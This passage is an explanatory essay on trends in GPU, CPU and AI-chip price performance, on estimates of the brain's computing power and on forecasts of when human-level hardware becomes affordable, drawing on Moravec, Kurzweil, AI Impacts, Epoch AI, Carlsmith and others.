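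Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a faster single-precision rate in *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022). Price performance improved tenfold every 8.2 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. When Epoch AI kept only the chip with the best price performance in each month, a tenfold gain took 9.8 years, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' 2017 range. Epoch AI found no clear difference between half and single precision, and criticised Bergal's five-year estimate because her method left only nine data points.

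*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), by two Cambridge economists, is the closest continuation of Nordhaus's work. It uses the SPEC benchmarks and the prices of chips rather than of complete computers. Its yearly rates are base-10 logarithms written as percentages, which makes them easy to misread. A rate of 20% means a fifth of an order of magnitude a year, or a tenfold gain in five years.

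Averaged over four SPEC tests, CPUs took 5.1 years per tenfold gain from 2000 to 2005 and 11.1 years from 2005 to 2015. After 2015 the average is about 70 years, but one test on which costs rose distorts it. The two tests that measure total work done while running many tasks at once give 20 and 24 years. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, although in their own price series the rate had already halved after 2005. They also found that GPU progress slowed after 2015, but they used Epoch AI's data, so this isn't independent evidence.

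Newer studies focus on the expensive chips that AI companies buy. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied theoretical peak speeds and launch prices from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar rose 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 41% for 16-bit, with much of the growth due to Tensor Cores. Launch prices rose almost 15% a year, which offset part of the gain in speed. The rate per dollar at which a chip can move data to and from its memory rose only 8% a year, or tenfold in about 31 years.

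Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing the total peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, so popular chips count for more. It also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

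The series covers only twelve quarters. Price performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar average rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Over nine years, that is a tenfold gain every 5.7 years.

| Source | Hardware and measure | Period | Years per tenfold gain |
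|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs, single precision | 2011–2017 | 10–16 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value GPUs, single precision | 2011–2020 | 17 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value GPUs, half-precision multiply-adds | 2015–2020 | 5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All GPUs, single precision | 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, average of SPEC tests | 2005–2015 | 11.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, single precision | 2015–2022 | 12.3 |
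| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips sold, adjusted for number length | 2023–2025 | 5.8 |

### Was the slowdown real?

Coyle and Hampton compared the same kind of CPU on successive versions of the same benchmark and found that progress slowed sharply. The slowdown also has a physical explanation. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip, but after that they could not.

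Single-precision price performance for GPUs has also grown more slowly than tenfold every four years in all of these studies. AI Impacts' estimate of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold gain is towards the slow end, partly because AI Impacts followed the best-value chips and partly because it measured a kind of arithmetic that was losing space on the chip. Comparing this estimate with a four-year rate made the slowdown look larger still. That rate came mostly from CPUs, and for FLOPS it came from a table that switches from one kind of hardware to another. The slowdown is much smaller when measured against the 7.7-year long-run rate for FLOPS.

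Price performance for AI chips has grown faster, with a tenfold gain every six to seven years on the 2026 estimates. Some of that growth came from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the formats can keep getting shorter. Even this growth is slower than the old trend of a tenfold gain every four years, which requires 78% a year. Epoch AI's estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year.

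## From a price trend to dates for human-level hardware

Turning a growth rate into a date requires other numbers, and the hardest to find is how much computing the brain does. The estimates that AI Impacts used differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS.

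As a check, Moravec rated the chess computer Deep Blue at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Moravec thought it plausible that a person could apply that fraction of their brainpower to chess. He had no separate evidence for the fraction, so the check adds little support for his brain figure.

His estimate also changed over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls starting in the 1970s with a trillion operations per second, based on switching in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He got his final figure of 100 trillion by scaling by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

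Kurzweil's figure in *The Singularity Is Near* is 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He had reached a similar number in 1999 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to simulate a brain, which depends on the level of detail. Participants in their workshop thought three levels most plausible:

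- A spiking neural network, which tracks when simplified neurons fire, needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS.
- An electrophysiological model, which divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and follows the electrical state of each, needs 10²² FLOPS.
- A model of the metabolome, which also follows about a hundred chemicals in each compartment, needs 10²⁵ FLOPS.

The first number may be an error. The roadmap lists 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per connection and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second. Correcting the number would delay the corresponding forecast by four years at AI Impacts' 2015 growth rate.

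### The April 2015 calculation

Grace (2015) priced each estimate at about $10⁻¹³ per FLOPS-hour. She first had to convert Moravec's figure from MIPS with the roadmap's formula:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

An MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. Raising 100 million to the power of 0.89 gives about 13 million, and multiplying by 2.3 gives 30 million MFLOPS, or 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS. At $10⁻¹³ per FLOPS-hour, a brain's worth of computing cost $3 an hour. Grace wrote that if this was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

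She then asked when each price would fall to the cost of a person paid $100 an hour, assuming prices fall tenfold every four years. A price of $100,000 an hour, for example, would have to fall a thousandfold, which would take 12 years.

| Estimate | FLOPS | Hourly price in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
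| Roadmap, spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Roadmap, electrophysiology | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Roadmap, metabolome | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The conversion from MIPS is rough. Sandberg and Bostrom thought 0.8 was a safe exponent, but their more reliable fits to five-year periods gave exponents close to 1. The $3 would become about $0.60 with an exponent of 0.8 and about $23 with an exponent of 1. The multiplier of 2.3 also varied between machines by a factor of at least 100. Even so, Moravec's estimate is probably below $100 an hour.

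The roadmap gives its own dates for a project that spends $1 million on hardware. With ordinary computers, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to improve tenfold every 6.4 years, the three levels become affordable in 2042, 2068 and 2087. With supercomputers, at 3.7 years per tenfold gain, the dates are 2019, 2033 and 2044. Grace considered her results basically in line with these.

The supercomputer dates seem to be for a budget of $100 million, not $1 million. Sandberg and Bostrom based their formula on Roadrunner, a machine that cost about $100 million and reached 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008. Yet their table gives 2008 as the year when $1 million would buy that speed. With $1 million, the formula gives 2026, 2041 and 2052, all within three years of Grace's dates. This agreement is unsurprising because both forecasts use almost the same growth rate.

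### Whether an affordable brain costs $1,000 or $1 million

Moravec expected suitable computers in the 2020s, while Grace put the date at about 2009, based on her reading of his estimate. They disagreed mainly about how much a buyer would pay. Their price figures were close, with Moravec's trend, extended to 2015, implying about $1 per GFLOPS, compared with AI Impacts' $3.

Moravec argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. He thought machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace calculated that a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker and lasts three years should be worth around $1 million. A $1,000 brain working 40 hours a week over the same three years would cost $0.16 an hour. The two budgets differ by a factor of 1,000, which is equivalent to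 12 years if prices fall tenfold every four years.

Grace's threshold makes more sense for replacing workers. Over three years of continuous use, a $20 million machine costs about $760 an hour. Moravec was therefore right that it couldn't compete with most people, but that doesn't justify waiting until the price reaches $1,000. He had a better reason to expect a delay, because he thought AI improved as researchers got faster machines, and they rarely got supercomputers.

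A later model from the Future of Humanity Institute draws the budget at random between $1 million and $1 billion.

In 2009 home computers ran at about 10,000 MIPS, four orders of magnitude short of Moravec's target. He postponed his forecast that year, saying the gap would take another 20 to 30 years to close, which implies a tenfold gain every 5 to 7.5 years. He thought price falls had slowed since 1990, but in 2015 Grace knew of no evidence for such a slowdown.

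### The same dates at slower growth rates

AI Impacts published the roadmap-based dates only for the four-year rate. The other two rows below are new calculations from the same 2015 prices, using the roadmap's long-run rate for FLOPS and the range from AI Impacts' 2017 check on graphics chips.

| Years per tenfold gain | 10¹⁸ FLOPS | 10²² FLOPS | 10²⁵ FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2027 | 2043 | 2055 |
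| 7.7 | 2038 | 2069 | 2092 |
| 10–16 | 2045–2063 | 2085–2127 | 2115–2175 |

The growth rate matters more for the more demanding estimates. Switching from the four-year rate to the slowest one delays the date for the spiking network estimate by 36 years and the date for the metabolome estimate by 120.

The later rows are probably too pessimistic, because the starting price of $3 per GFLOPS was probably too high. AI Impacts got this figure from benchmark results for 22 machines that looked cost-effective, but acknowledged that these were probably not the cheapest, and later came to doubt the figure. The roadmap mentions a debate over whether consumer graphics chips already cost about $0.20 per GFLOPS in 2008.

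The 2017 data imply that the best graphics chips of 2015 cost about $0.045 per GFLOPS at their theoretical peak. At that price, hardware for the spiking network would have cost about $1,500 an hour. If prices fall tenfold every 10 to 16 years, it would cost $100 an hour between 2027 and 2034. For this estimate, the lower starting price offsets most of the delay from the slower fall in prices. An actual simulation would cost more, because chips run below their theoretical peak.

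### The December 2017 formula

AI Impacts replaced the separate dates with one formula in 2017:

T = log(H/C) / log R

T is the number of years until hardware becomes human-level, H is the FLOPS per dollar needed at that point, C is the current FLOPS per dollar, and R is the factor by which FLOPS per dollar grows each year.

For H, AI Impacts used its own estimate of the brain's computing power, based on how fast the brain moves information internally. In July 2015, it had put that speed at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS and the cost of matching it at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. In 2017, it used TEPS as a proxy for computing power and got 1–34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. A worker at $100 an hour costs about $2.6 million over three years, so to match that cost, human-level hardware has to provide 4 billion to 130 billion FLOPS per dollar.

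C ranges from 0.3 billion to 30 billion FLOPS per dollar, which matches the range of $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS in AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015, updated November 2017). R ranges from 1.16, the slow recent rate, to 1.78, the four-year rate.

The earliest date combines the lowest H with the highest C, and the latest date does the opposite:

log(4/30) / log 1.16 = −14 years

log(130/0.3) / log 1.16 = 41 years

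A negative result means that hardware passed the threshold in the past. The full range runs from about 2003 to 2058.

Both ends of the published range use the slowest growth rate. This gives the widest possible range, because slow growth puts a past crossing further back and a future one further ahead, but it also means the four-year rate has no effect. At that rate (R = 1.78), the range would be −3.5 to 10.5 years, or roughly 2014 to 2028. With H and C at the middle of their ranges, measured in orders of magnitude, the wait is about 14 years at the slow rate and 3.5 years at the fast one.

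In the formula, current prices (C) contribute slightly more uncertainty than the brain (H). C spans two orders of magnitude, equivalent to 31 years at the slow growth rate, and H spans about one and a half, equivalent to 23 years. The choice of growth rate changes the length of the whole range by a factor of almost four.

But the range for H doesn't account for doubts about whether TEPS are a good way to measure the brain. The wider set of estimates, from Moravec's to the metabolome, spans 11.5 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about 180 years at the slow rate. The brain's computing power is therefore by far the largest source of uncertainty, and better price data can do little to reduce that uncertainty.

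AI Impacts also ran the calculation with full probability distributions instead of endpoints. The narrower estimates of the brain's computing power gave −14 to 22 years until human-level hardware, and a very wide set gave −31 to 99. AI Impacts weighted the narrower version 60% and the wider one 40%. It put the chance that human-level hardware already existed at 30%, the chance that it would arrive between then and 2040 at 45%, and the chance of a later date at 25%. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

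Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would be enough to match the brain, and less than 10% likely that it would take more than 10²¹. AI Impacts' budget would buy 10¹⁵ FLOPS at about $2.60 per GFLOPS, slightly below the price the group had found in 2015. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, human-level hardware had almost certainly arrived by 2017.

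### From running a brain to training one

In his Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser gave little weight to Grace's dates of 2027 to 2055, but he found it interesting that such forecasts agreed so closely with expert opinion. In a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. Muehlhauser recognised that this agreement is weak support, because Moravec's and Kurzweil's well-known forecasts may have influenced the experts.

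Moravec answered the objection that software is the real bottleneck by arguing that software tends to follow hardware. When computers reached about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed features. Past 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. His examples show that faster machines made learning practical, but they don't show that all the missing software would appear once the hardware was cheap.

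Machine learning makes the objection more specific, because a system has to be trained before anyone can use it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The price of running a brain for an hour doesn't include the cost of training.

Moravec had anticipated part of the problem in 1998. He suggested that factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the training, and that manufacturers would copy the result into every robot. This could spread the cost of training over many robots, but somebody would still need the larger computer first.

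Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used AI Impacts' figures to estimate how large that computer would have to be. He assumed that an AI might learn as efficiently as a child and calculated the computing needed to run a brain for 18 years. The median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected, 10¹⁸ FLOPS, gives about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Moravec's estimate gives about 2 × 10²², less than DeepMind had already used to train its Go program AlphaGo Zero.

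AI systems might learn more slowly than children. AlphaGo Zero needed 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person about 300 years at an hour a game. Carey therefore also considered a brain running for 300 years. He thought human-level AI could arrive after that point, because general intelligence may require more examples than Go, or before it, because an AI could start with existing knowledge.

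At the time, the computing used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. Carey calculated that rising costs would end this growth within 3.5 to 10 years, using AI Impacts' range of 4 to 12 years per tenfold fall in price. If the growth lasted another 3.5 years, the computing used would pass the 18-year mark at the median estimate. The growth didn't continue at that pace. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, roughly the same as AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

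A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On AI and Compute* (2019), argues that Carey set the threshold too high and that Moravec's and Kurzweil's lower figures are better. Most of the higher estimates are for simulating a physical brain in detail, which may take far more computing than reproducing the brain's useful work. This is a good reason to doubt that AI needs 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOPS, though it can't show that the lower figures are correct.

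Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy turned the training approach into a full forecast in 2020, partly using Carlsmith's work. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares her forecast with what happened next. The forecast centred on the 2050s, which is too late according to the post. Cotra was roughly right about hardware prices and spending, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%.

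The amount of computing used in training, including the effect of longer training runs, grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made that computing three times as effective each year. Measured in orders of magnitude, computing therefore contributed slightly more than half of the progress. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that a new kind of AI might make such calculations irrelevant, but the post reports no shift that large so far. This record supports Moravec's view that computing drives AI progress, although a forecast that ignored software would have missed nearly half of that progress.

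### The near dates in 2026

Moravec's prediction of cheap brain-scale hardware in the 2020s has held up well. Based on the AMD graphics card on the extended version of Kurzweil's chart, 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS of theoretical peak performance cost about $380 in 2023, not counting the rest of the computer. His later forecast of 2029 to 2039 put the date too late.

Grace's date of 2019 for Kurzweil's estimate was also close. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, an Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 and ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOPS. A hundred of them would have provided 10¹⁶ FLOPS for about $38 an hour, with the purchase price spread over three years.

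The 2027 date for the spiking network looks a few years too early. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that emulating a human brain would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or $2 per chip per hour. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so 10¹⁸ FLOPS costs about $2,000 an hour. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every six to seven years, that would fall to $100 an hour in the mid-2030s. The AMD card's purchase price gives about $480 an hour, which would bring the date closer to 2030. Neither calculation allows for memory or for moving data between chips, which may limit a brain simulation more than arithmetic does.

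Human-level AI did not arrive in 2009 or 2019, when hardware for the two lowest estimates was supposed to become affordable. By Grace's reasoning, this counts against the idea that hardware matching those estimates is nearly enough for human-level AI. But AI has since improved quickly. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described systems that could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and could almost do some that take a day. By the end of 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

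Companies increased their spending on computing before a brain's worth of it cost as little as a worker. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold every 1.6 years. If price performance grew tenfold every six to seven years, it accounts for about a quarter of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest came from higher spending. On current trends, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost $200 billion, 200,000 times the $1 million that Grace had expected someone to pay for a computer that could replace a person.
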